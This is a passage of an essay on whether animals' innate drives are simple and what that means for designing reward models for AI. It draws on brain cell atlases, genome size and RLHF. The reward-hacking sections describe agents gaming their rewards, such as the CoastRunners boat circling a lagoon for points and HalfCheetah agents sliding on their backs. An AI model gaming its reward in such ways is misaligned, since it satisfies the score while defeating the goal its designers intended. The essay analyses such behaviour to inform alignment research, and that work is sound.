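# Why innate drives may be simple, and what that means for designing reward models

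## Reward functions, innate drives and the argument from evolution

An innate drive, such as hunger, thirst or pain, is a genetically specified circuit that makes some states rewarding or aversive to an animal without prior learning. Its close counterpart in artificial intelligence is the reward function, a rule that scores what a system does or experiences so that the system can learn from the scores. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, study the comparison because animals are the oldest working example of flexible learners controlled by mostly fixed rewards.

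Some researchers think evolution steers brains with a few crude drives, and that designers of AI rewards should keep them simple too. Others think innate drives are elaborate and that AI rewards are far too simple by comparison.

### Reward, value and policy in one agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with scores instead of correct answers. In 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its one-line reward function gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward until the game ended.

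That line isn't enough to choose moves by, because in the middle of a game nearly every legal move earns the same immediate reward, zero. The program also needs a value function, which is the agent's learned prediction of future reward from each position. In AlphaZero, a neural network computes this function, and v(s) is the result it predicts from position s. Suppose v(s) is 0.2 and AlphaZero goes on to win, which counts as 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error for this position and the others in the game. After millions of games, the value function responds to exposed kings and trapped bishops, though neither appears in the reward function.

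The policy is the agent's learned way of choosing actions. AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability. A search through likely continuations refines those probabilities, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the refined ones.

A very short rule therefore produced chess judgement that takes millions of learned weights to store. If the two signs in the rule were swapped, the same training would produce an agent skilled at losing. People easily confuse the reward function with the value function when they talk about what an agent "wants", and this confusion causes much of the disagreement about whether human drives are simple.

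### Reward models

Chess has a rule for winning. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a helpful answer or a tactful email, so developers of language models train a second network to do the scoring. A reward model is a trained network that serves as a reward function, and the usual way to make one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same request, a and b, and pick the better one; in some versions another AI system does the picking. The reward model r gives each answer a number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 then turns the two numbers into a probability:

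P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If r(a) is 2.0 and r(b) is 0.5, then exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers a is about 0.82. If the judge picked a, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the judge picked b, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, training pushes the scores closer together, about four and a half times as strongly. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to match the judges' choices as closely as the network allows.

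Developers then train the language model against these scores. The language model is the policy, an answer is an action, and r supplies the reward. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction, and a single score has no meaning on its own. The comparisons cover only answers that judges saw. The score for any other answer is an extrapolation, and the policy keeps producing new answers during training.

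### Innate drives and the two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, a division that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces little of use at birth and builds its model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs the reflexes that an animal needs from birth and sends the learning subsystem the signals it learns from.

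In this view, humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because the learning parts of their brains receive different signals, even though those parts have largely the same structure. In AI terms, the steering subsystem's drives make up the brain's reward function, while the value function and the policy belong to the learning subsystem.

Beren Millidge, a researcher in both neuroscience and machine learning, is more specific in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). Millidge assigns the basic work of value and policy to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum. These structures estimate how good the present state is and propose actions, and dopamine transmits the reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is

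error = reward received + value of the new state − value of the old state.

If a rat's value function assigns a value of 0.3 to pressing a lever, and the press brings food worth 1 with no further reward to come, the error is 0.7 and the value of pressing goes up. Neuroscientists still disagree about how closely the brain's learning matches AI's reinforcement learning algorithms, but the analogy depends only on something innate providing scores that something else learns from.

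Natural selection has favoured innate rewards for things such as food, warmth, play and exploration, which tended to go along with surviving and leaving offspring. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what selection favours. The innate part never scores evolutionary success itself, and Marblestone points out that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to shape an animal's behaviour. The steering subsystem has limited means of detecting even these proxies. It has its own sensory equipment, including the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that responds quickly to motion, faces and threats. But it holds no representation of a scientist or a professional reputation, so a drive can apply to such things only with the help of learning.

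The relative strength of drives can change even in a mostly hardwired system. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that adopts Byrnes's division, notes that puberty, body fat and social dominance all have this effect. The review likens these changes to updating a variable in a program, as opposed to the wholesale adjustment of weights in the cortex.

### Reward hacking

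An agent can sometimes earn a proxy reward without achieving the goal it stands for. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example in AI, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

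The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Reward hacking, also commonly called specification gaming, means scoring high on the reward function in a way its designer did not want. The boat agent's learning was working properly. According to Byrnes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the learning algorithm systematically shapes the value function into a good predictor of the reward function. If circling in a lagoon earns more reward than racing, better learning makes an agent more likely to circle.

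The boat race is weaker evidence against simple rewards than it first appears, because the score failed by measuring the wrong thing. A reward for finishing position would have been at least as simple and would have removed the incentive to stay in the lagoon, but a beginner that never finishes would have learned very little from it.

Most of the remedies in OpenAI's post relied on richer sources of reward. One was to have the agent imitate human players, another to let people rate its runs, and a third to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function from them. Clark and Amodei warned that if a neural network does the extrapolating, the resulting reward function could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. Such regions are part of a reward function's exploitable surface, meaning the set of reachable inputs or actions that it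 scores much too high. The lagoon was part of the exploitable surface of a handwritten reward function, but learned ones have exploitable surfaces too, and later experiments have measured what happens when training optimizes hard against learned reward functions.

### Two arguments from evolution

The argument for simple rewards has four steps.

1. Innate drives are simple.
2. They are simple because elaborate drives would work worse, and not merely because evolution could not build them.
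3. The same reason applies to the rewards that engineers give AI systems.
4. So engineers should keep reward models simple.

The argument from evolution depends mostly on the claim that elaborate drives would work worse. Wheels are hard to grow, so their absence in animals is no reason to build cars without them. Drives might likewise be simple because the genome has little room for elaborate ones, or because genes cannot refer to concepts that a brain will learn only years later. An engineer with ample storage and a large set of labelled examples has neither limit, and could ignore evolution's example if these limits were the whole explanation. But the example would matter if elaborate drives gave a clever animal more ways to satisfy them without any benefit to its survival or reproduction. An engineer's elaborate reward model would then carry the same risk, and the learner might be much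 better than an animal at finding such ways.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes raises a separate difficulty with reasoning from drives to AI rewards. A reward model from RLHF approximates the preferences of human adults, which come from drives plus decades of learning. Byrnes's example is laughter. The innate drive behind it is probably some odd combination of hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, and it is little like an adult's sense of humour, which is what a reward model captures. If that is right, the simplicity of drives is poor evidence about how complicated a reward model should be. A defender of the argument can answer that a reward model still plays the same role as a drive. The learner optimises against it, so it is open to the same kind of exploitation whatever it was built to imitate. That answer seems sound, but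 the defender must then show that complexity makes exploitation worse.

The rival argument has the same form and the opposite conclusion.

1. Innate drives are elaborate: there are many of them, with their own triggers and conditions, and they hold one another in check.
2. This elaborateness is why animals mostly pursue sensible goals.
3. The rewards of AI systems are thin by comparison.
4. So AI rewards are under-specified, and engineers should make them richer.

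*Cellular Scaling Laws* comes closest to stating the argument from evolution in full. According to the review, an animal can fail in many ways and gets no second attempt, so its reward function has to cover a vast range of contingencies, with aversions that run from thirst, itch and nausea to loneliness and embarrassment. Developers of language models, by contrast, usually add alignment by fine-tuning an already trained network on a reward inferred from preference judgements. *Cellular Scaling Laws* concludes that the alignment problem may be one of "architectural under-specification".

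The hedge is appropriate because the review's main evidence is the great variety of cell types in the steering regions, and some of that variety serves breathing and swallowing, which are not rewards. The review also does not test whether elaborate drives are what keep animals behaving sensibly. It gives examples of processed sugar, addictive substances and social media hijacking people's drives, so whatever protection elaborate drives provide is far from complete.

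Few writers endorse either argument in full, but their leanings are clear enough. Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes human values as habits of valuing things, activated by particular contexts. They trace these values to "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry", a claim that *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the theory, calls bold. Pope and Belrose also stress that human drives are relatively simple, but they use this to argue that AI will be controllable, which is different from advising that reward models be kept small. Millidge calls the primary rewards of humans "extremely underspecified" once basic needs are met, and thinks most human values come from language and culture. Marblestone leans the other way, describing the brain's training signals as "much more diverse, elaborate, and species specific" than those in today's AI. *Cellular Scaling Laws* goes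 furthest in that direction with its "high-dimensional" reward function.

Byrnes does not fit neatly into either camp. He agrees that drives are simple compared with a large trained network, and he guesses that the part related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). But he does not find this reassuring, because nobody knows what those lines are.

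Millidge calls human rewards underspecified, while *Cellular Scaling Laws* uses nearly the same word for the rewards of AI. Both arguments depend on what "simple" means. One measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in a stated language. A reward model with billions of weights is far more complicated by this measure than hundreds of lines of pseudocode, so the complaint that AI rewards are thin looks plainly false. Another measure is the number of separate signals. The same reward model reduces every answer to a single score, so it looks thin beside a brain in which different groups of cells drive thirst, itch and the distress of isolation.

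## How simple innate drives are

The number of drives in a brain need not match the number of signals that its learning parts receive. Fifty drives could add up to one score before any learning takes place, or a single drive could send out fifty different signals. "Simple" can therefore refer to at least four properties of a set of drives:

- description length, in bits
- the number of distinct drives
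- signal dimension, the number of separate values that reach the learner at each moment
- running cost, the neurons and energy it takes to compute those values

### Hunger on all four measures

Hunger can look like one line of code. Suppose d is an animal's energy deficit, the gap between the energy it should have in store and the energy it has. A hunger drive could reward any fall in the deficit:

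reward = d before − d after

If eating a seed reduces a mouse's deficit from 5 units to 3, the reward is 2. A mouse with no deficit gets no reward from the same seed.

The line is short only because it takes the deficit, d, as given. A mouse has no sensor that measures the deficit directly, so its brain has to estimate it from leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, and from other clues such as blood sugar and the stretching of the stomach. Digestion is also slow, so a reward that waited for the energy to arrive would come too late to teach the mouse which seeds were worth finding. More rules are therefore needed to give some reward for taste and texture in advance.

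Description length depends on the language. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of an object's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. That difference hardly matters for something as big as a trained neural network. But the translator can be longer than a rule like a hunger drive, so calling the rule short means little unless we know what the language already contains.

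Hunger could also be one drive, two opposed ones, or three or more, depending on how finely we divide it. Neuroscientists have often explained it with two opposed groups of cells in the hypothalamus, one that makes a molecule called AgRP and promotes eating, and one that uses the gene *Pomc* and curbs it. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) identifies thousands of kinds of cell in the mouse brain, and the gene for AgRP and *Pomc* are each highly active in only one or a few of them. But these two groups are not the whole explanation. The Transmitter's *Neural circuits* page describes a newly found type of leptin-sensitive cell that also curbs hunger, and does so quickly.

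In the formula above, hunger has a signal dimension of one. The learner may also sense how hungry the animal is, which lets it learn that a food lever is worth pressing before a meal but not after. This hunger level is information about the animal's state rather than a second reward.

Hunger probably takes little computation. Most cell types in the steering regions are rare, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* uses a population of a few thousand neurons as its example of a rare one. Yao and colleagues sampled 7 million cells, about 5% of a mouse brain, so the whole brain has about 140 million. If three groups of 3,000 neurons ran the hunger drive, they would make up about one brain cell in 15,000. Finding food takes far more energy than running those neurons would, but that energy isn't spent on computing the reward.

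The same measures give quite different results for the two artificial reward functions described earlier.

| Measure | Hunger in a mouse | AlphaZero's rule for winning | Reward model from RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | One line if something else measures the deficit, many more if not | One line, plus the rules of chess | Often billions of learned weights |
| Number of drives | One, two, or three or more | One | One overall judgement that mixes many qualities |
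| Signal dimension | One | One | One |
| Running cost | Probably some thousands of neurons | Almost nothing | A pass through a large network for every answer |

### What the cell atlases counted

The best evidence that drives are complicated comes from two atlases of the adult mouse brain, which separate teams published in December 2023. Both teams grouped cells with similar patterns of gene activity and treated each group as a type.

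Yao and colleagues kept about 4 million cells after quality checks and measured another 4.3 million in brain slices to locate each cell type. They found 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) used cell nuclei instead of whole cells, about 4.4 million of them from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They kept splitting clusters as long as at least three marker genes separated the halves. This gave 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal.

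Yao and colleagues also grouped related clusters into "neighbourhoods". The table below gives the numbers for neurons. Its rows add up to more than 5,205 because several hundred clusters of inhibitory neurons, from the front of the hypothalamus and nearby areas, appear in both the second and third rows.

| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and related areas | 517 |
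| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The rows for the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain total 3,875 clusters, nearly three quarters of all neuronal clusters (about two thirds without the shared clusters), even though these regions are small. The pallium (the cortex, hippocampus and related areas) has 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major brain structure. Yao and colleagues sampled orders of magnitude more cells from the pallium but found only an intermediate number of types, so thin sampling of the cortex can't explain the difference.

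Langlieb and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure. For each small region of the brain, they counted how many cell types it takes to account for 95% of the spots to which they could assign a cell type. The number was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the hindbrain. The two teams used different samples and clustering methods, so I don't expect later work to overturn the basic pattern.

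However, Yao and colleagues found that the many types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more closely than the fewer types in the cortex do. They also found more clusters in a single area of cortex than in many nuclei (small clumps of neurons) of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus and brainstem have more types overall because their cells change from one nucleus to the next, while neighbouring areas of cortex contain largely the same mixture of cells.

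The number of types also varies between studies. Yao and colleagues found 39 clusters of dopamine neurons in a single midbrain group, but Langlieb and colleagues found 13 in the whole brain. Differences in how the teams split clusters and decided which cells release dopamine could contribute to this gap. Clusters are therefore a poor unit for counting drives, even if the comparison between regions is sound.

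### Why steering regions might need so many types

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who also worked on Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, propose an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws*. They argue that the two subsystems grow in different ways, each following a power law:

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^k

Types increase more slowly than neurons in the learning subsystem, where k is less than 1, and faster than neurons in the steering subsystem, where k is greater than 1. For example, if k were 0.2 in the learning subsystem and 1.2 in the steering subsystem (made-up values), multiplying the neurons by ten would multiply the types by about 1.6 in the first and about 16 in the second.

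Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what the neurons do. The cortex runs a general learning algorithm, and more copies of the same circuit let it store more of what it learns. In human ancestors, the cortex doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in about 6 million years, mostly by adding more of the existing kinds of cell. But a larger cortex can't supply a new innate reaction, because each reaction has its own inputs, outputs and timing, and so needs its own circuit.

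Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to "business logic", which is code that implements particular rules, such as those in tax law. The tax rules for second homes can't be derived from general principles, so a programmer has to write them in, along with their exceptions. Chen and Macosko think evolution likewise had to deal with an animal's contingencies one by one, while the cortex can compress visual input into general patterns such as edges and faces.

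In swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla activates dozens of muscles in the head in a precise order. The circuit also has to adjust to breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and to what is in the mouth and stomach. Swallowing is reportedly one of hundreds of such patterns.

The explanation is plausible, but the scaling law has weaker support than the atlases. The counts that Chen and Macosko plot compare regions of the mouse brain, which is only indirect evidence about how brains evolve. A law with k above 1 must also break down eventually. With my made-up value of 1.2, every tenfold increase in neurons would leave the average type with 37% fewer neurons, and Chen and Macosko say that a type needs some spare cells to survive injury and produce a clear signal. Their qualitative claim, that the steering subsystem grows mainly by adding new kinds of circuit, doesn't depend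 on an exact power law.

### From drives to cell types

Marblestone had suspected before the atlases appeared that the brain's training signals were complicated. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple loss functions. A loss function measures the error a learner tries to reduce, such as how badly a language model predicts the next word. Marblestone's hunch is that evolution built much of its complexity into the brain's loss functions, with different functions for different brain areas, switched on at different stages of development.

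Marblestone's claim about loss functions covers more than rewards. For example, a brain area might learn to predict the next sound from the last one, and the loss function for that task wouldn't make any sound pleasant or unpleasant. So even if the claim is right, we couldn't infer from it how many loss functions belong to drives.

Patel asked Marblestone why each reward function would need its own cell type. Marblestone replied that in the cortex, genes can lay down a rough network and leave learning to adjust the connections. An innate spider reflex has to work without learning, so particular neurons must connect to particular others from the start. He thinks the neurons most likely do this by carrying different surface molecules, so that two cells connect only if their molecules match. Cells with different molecules are different cell types. He allows that some other special wiring rule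 might produce the same connections.

Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, takes up Patel's question in *Cell types* (2026), an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. He now sees cell types as a useful way to think about innate behaviour and reward, though he had tended to think of them as an "implementation detail". He starts from a point made by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that all primary rewards are internal. Steak, for example, is rewarding because circuits in the brain give a positive value to its fat, salt, heat and texture, and genes have to specify those circuits. People learn to value money, by contrast, through the primary rewards it brings.

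Mineault then links what genes can encode to the brain's wiring, and the wiring to cell types. I find this a convincing account of how a drive gets into the brain. If it is right, a species with many separately wired drives should have many cell types in its steering regions, as the mouse does.

### From cell types back to drives

People often use the atlases to make the reverse inference, from many cell types to many rewards. That inference is much weaker, because a hardwired circuit needs distinguishable cells whether or not it is involved in reward. The retina, for example, has dozens of neuron types, many of which perform their own visual computation, but it doesn't reward an animal for anything.

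Chen and Macosko also list functions of the steering regions other than reward, including control of breathing, arousal, sleep and temperature. Swallowing is a poor example of a complicated reward function, because an animal can swallow correctly without learning anything from it. Some circuits are harder to classify. Shivering is a reflex, but cold is also unpleasant, and the same temperature signals could drive both the reflex and the discomfort.

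Researchers have tied some cell groups directly to drives. According to Chen and Macosko, stimulating particular groups in rodents can produce thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain and hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. It has also produced déjà vu, which isn't obviously a reward or a punishment, so a striking experience doesn't show that the stimulated region was part of the reward function.

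Studies of social behaviour suggest that a single drive can depend on its own conditions. Asterisk describes a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that govern a need for company. Isolation is unpleasant for a mouse and makes it seek others and become more sociable when it meets them again, much as a missed meal leads to a larger one. In another part of the hypothalamus, neurons that respond to the hormone progesterone switch female mice between accepting and rejecting males, according to Neuroscience News. Yao and colleagues found 26 cell clusters that come mostly or entirely from one sex, most of them in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain and areas closely related to the hypothalamus. Those are reasonable places to find differences in mating and parental drives, though the atlas doesn't show what the cells do.

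If one in ten of the 3,875 clusters in the three rows for the steering regions contributed to drives, that would be nearly 400 clusters. I chose that fraction only for illustration, and several cell types may take part in one drive, as they do in hunger. But even after a large reduction, there could still be many more drives than the short list of food, warmth, sex and pain that "crude" might suggest.

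Nobody can replace the guess with a measurement yet. When scientists published a first draft of a similar atlas for humans, The New York Times (2023) reported that they had "only a dim notion" of what the newly discovered cells do. Gene activity alone can't settle the question, and existing atlases don't combine a cell's genes with its shape and electrical behaviour, according to *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026). A map of connections would help more, because it could show which cells feed into reward signals. No such map of a mammal's reward circuits exists, according to IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment*, an essay that argues for making one.

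### Hundreds or thousands of lines

The main argument that innate drives are simple is that they would take relatively few lines to describe. Byrnes roughly estimates that compassion and norm-following would take hundreds of lines, and the full set of human drives would take thousands.

Even so, the guesses are useful because the difference in size is so large. If the full set of drives takes 3,000 lines of 40 characters each, it comes to 120,000 characters, or about 120 kilobytes. A reward model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 14 gigabytes, which is more than 100,000 times as much. Even if Byrnes's guess is a hundred times too low, the reward model is still over a thousand times larger.

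The comparison is partly unfair because much of what the reward model stores is knowledge of language, which it needs to understand the answers it scores. Pseudocode such as "if a small dark thing is skittering towards you, flinch" leaves out the equivalent knowledge of how to detect the small dark thing. Patel raised this objection with Marblestone, noting that an innate visual system would need connections to the spider reflex, to love and to much else. Marblestone agreed that this was still complicated, and thought it was one more reason for genes to devote so much to the steering subsystem.

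Including the detectors would make the innate rules longer, perhaps by a lot, but the detectors can be crude. Marblestone gives the example of a spider detector that responds to something small, dark and high in contrast moving fast towards the body. Many other things would trigger it, and it would miss a spider sitting still. The cortex learns the full concept of a spider, including the word and the pictures in books. The size of the genome also limits how elaborate the whole collection of detectors can be.

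The two sides disagree less about how complex innate drives are than their wording suggests. In the same conversation, Patel proposed that evolution could have written "a thousand lines" of reward function without using much space, and Marblestone, who thinks evolution built "a lot of complexity" into loss functions, agreed. A thousand lines is much more than AlphaZero's one line for winning at chess, but very little compared with a network's billions of weights.

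Byrnes doesn't think a brain's objective has to be simple in the stronger sense of having only a few parts. Many birds build nests without ever having seen one, and many prey animals flee the smell of a predator they have never met. The animals haven't had a chance to learn the benefits of this behaviour, so it has to come from a reflex or a drive, and each case adds some parts to the objective.

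One general drive could explain what look like several separate ones. People enjoy music, mountain views and the answers to trivia questions, and evolution could have produced this with three drives, or with a single curiosity drive that rewards learning something new. Listing everything an animal finds rewarding will therefore tend to overestimate the number of drives. But curiosity seems unlikely to explain nest-building or the fear of a particular smell, so it reduces the count, but not to a handful.

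### How many numbers the learner receives

Signal dimension is the measure on which the evidence has changed most. On the classic account, dopamine neurons broadcast one number, the reward prediction error. If so, the number of drives makes no difference to the dimension of the signal. A hundred drives can go into a calculation whose result is one number:

reward = f(hunger, thirst, pain, loneliness, …)

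Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem "high-dimensional". They also describe it as an arbiter that weighs an animal's competing needs and turns them into the common currency of pleasure, pain and drive. These descriptions are compatible if the dimensions are inputs to f. They don't show that the learner receives many separate rewards.

Research from 2025 complicates the single-number account. Neuroscience News reports that populations of dopamine neurons carried information about when a reward might come and how large it might be, as in an AI method called distributional reinforcement learning. In the standard version of this method, units learn different predictions from the same rewards because some respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones.

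Suppose a lever gives either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A unit that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises will settle on a prediction of 5. A unit that learns four times as fast from good surprises will settle on 8, because 4 × (10 − 8) = 8 − 0. A unit with the opposite bias will settle on 2. If the lever then gives 5 drops, the three errors are 0, −3 and +3, which together carry information about the spread of outcomes. But all three come from a single reward, the juice, and the reward function needed no extra rules. This kind of variety therefore shows that the learning is sophisticated and isn't evidence for more drives.

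Signals about different features would be better evidence, and the clearest case is the fruit fly. Its brain has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. According to Asterisk, these can respond to combinations of features of the fly's internal state and to some external cues. Each kind sends its signal to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. The fly could therefore learn about food in one compartment and about danger in another, without first reducing everything to a single score.

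It's harder to say how far this applies to mammals. In Yao and colleagues' atlas, 35 of the 39 midbrain clusters of dopamine neurons also release glutamate (the brain's main excitatory transmitter), GABA (its main inhibitory one) or both. So the cells differ and could easily send different signals, but we can't tell from the chemicals a neuron releases which events make it fire.

Songbirds show that the calculation behind a signal can be complicated even if the signal is low-dimensional. When a young bird practises alone, some of its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note came out closer to its tutor's song or further from it. When it sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird needs a memory of the tutor's song, a comparison for each note and a rule about when to stop correcting itself to produce what may be a single number.

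Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem sends the learning subsystem many other signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands. Most of them indicate events such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing a predator, and the learning subsystem uses them to predict when such events will happen again. Only one of the resulting predictions is about how rewarding a thought is overall. On this view, the brain has a high-dimensional teaching signal but a reward that is close to one-dimensional. It would therefore be a mistake to compare all the brain's teaching signals with a reward model's single score, since a language model also learns from other sources, mainly from predicting text.

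### The version of the premise that survives

The argument for simple rewards starts from the claim that innate drives are simple. If this means that there are only a few drives, it is probably false for mammals. The atlases can't show how many there are, but they fit well with direct evidence of separate circuits for thirst, itch, nausea, social contact and much else, many with their own conditions. If it means that the learner receives a single number, it may be roughly true of reward in mammals, but the dopamine evidence is too unsettled to support an argument.

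The claim that innate drives are simple is much better supported if "simple" means that they are short to describe and take little computation to run. There are many drives, but each relies on crude cues and uses few neurons. The rules for all of them together probably contain far less information than a brain learns in a lifetime or a large reward model stores. I'm fairly confident of this, mainly because the gap is so large that even bad errors in the estimates wouldn't close it. Since evolution evidently kept adding drives, the rest of the argument has to explain why the rules for each one stayed short and crude.

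## What genes can and cannot write into a drive

Evolution may have kept each drive short and crude simply because it couldn't build a better one, or couldn't without using too many resources. The genome is small, mutations keep damaging it, neural circuits use energy, and it is hard to connect a drive to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Each of these limits matters to an engineer only if it also applies to computers.

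### Room in the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair has one of four values, so it holds at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc.

A complete list of the brain's connections would be far too large to fit in the genome. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The brain has some 10¹⁴ connections, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per connection, which *Lost in translation* considers implausibly low, the genome would be about 16,000 times too small. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

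Genes get through the bottleneck by encoding rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. A short rule can also have a complicated result. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. *The Genomic Code* (2024) similarly compares the genome to a generative model, a network that stores a few compressed variables and unpacks them into something much more detailed, such as an image. So a small genome can build an elaborate brain, but it can't supply more arbitrary detail than its instructions contain.

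Drives consist largely of arbitrary detail, such as which smells to avoid. Byrnes's guess of thousands of lines of pseudocode for the full set of human drives came to about 120 kilobytes. Comparisons between species suggest that selection preserves 3 to 15 percent of the human genome, according to Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. That leaves 23 to 116 megabytes for building the entire body. Genes don't store pseudocode, and nobody knows how much DNA a line of it corresponds to, but 120 kilobytes is about half a percent of the lower figure.

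The wiring of drives also seems small enough for genes to specify, provided they specify it by cell type. The mouse atlas had 3,875 neuron clusters in the rows for the steering regions. A table recording whether each ordered pair of clusters connects would take about 15 million bits, or less than 2 megabytes. Real circuits also need connection strengths and timings, but most pairs of types probably don't connect, so the table would be easy to compress.

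Limited storage in the genome therefore can't explain why any particular drive is crude, because a version with ten times the detail would also have fit. It does rule out a drive as large as a modern reward model, since a 14-gigabyte model is 18 times the size of the whole human genome.

Zador suspects that the genome's small size may even be useful, since evolution could have enlarged it. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. But Galeota-Sprung and colleagues note that genome size has little to do with an organism's apparent complexity, and that inactive transposable elements (stretches of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome) make up half to two thirds of human DNA. The lungfish shows that cells can carry more DNA, but it doesn't show that selection could keep forty times as many useful sites working.

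### Squeezing a network through a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) models the bottleneck with two artificial neural networks to test how much ability can pass through it. A large "p-network" performs a task, and a much smaller "g-network" represents the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. It has too few parameters to store every connection separately, so it has to encode rules that generate them.

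Training alternates between the two networks. The p-network trains on the task for a while, the g-network learns to approximate the resulting weights, and the p-network starts the next round from this approximation. The final test measures how well a newly generated p-network performs before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
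|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10 percent. The g-network had therefore encoded where each connection belonged, not just the typical range of strengths. In the video game BeamRider, performance without training remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

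The most interesting result for alignment comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running forward quickly. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble along on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as a normal gait. Networks that had passed through a 4.9-fold bottleneck used only conventional gaits. They also adapted faster when the simulation's gravity increased by half. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that compression discouraged reward hacking.

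The g-network compressed the policy, while the reward function was the same in both conditions, so a slide on the back would still have earned a high score. The result suggests that a policy with a short description is less likely to find strange tricks, at least in this one simulation and at mild compression. It is not evidence about whether a short reward function is harder to exploit than a long one.

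Compression didn't always help with new tasks either. A p-network initialised by a g-network trained on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Moving from photographs to house numbers went better. When the researchers carried over only the first layer through the bottleneck, the network reached 50 percent performance in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. Carrying over the last two layers slowed learning.

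Engineers have plenty of storage, so the bottleneck is optional for them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting quirks in its training data, and *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which artificial networks benefit from the same principle. A developer with few human comparisons might want a compressed reward model for this reason. But this is ordinary statistical advice, and whether it is good depends on how much data the developer has, not on the size of animal genomes.

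### Mutation

A longer set of instructions also gives mutations more to damage. The classic measure of the harm is the mutation load, which is how far average fitness falls below that of an individual with no harmful mutations:

load = 1 − exp(−U)

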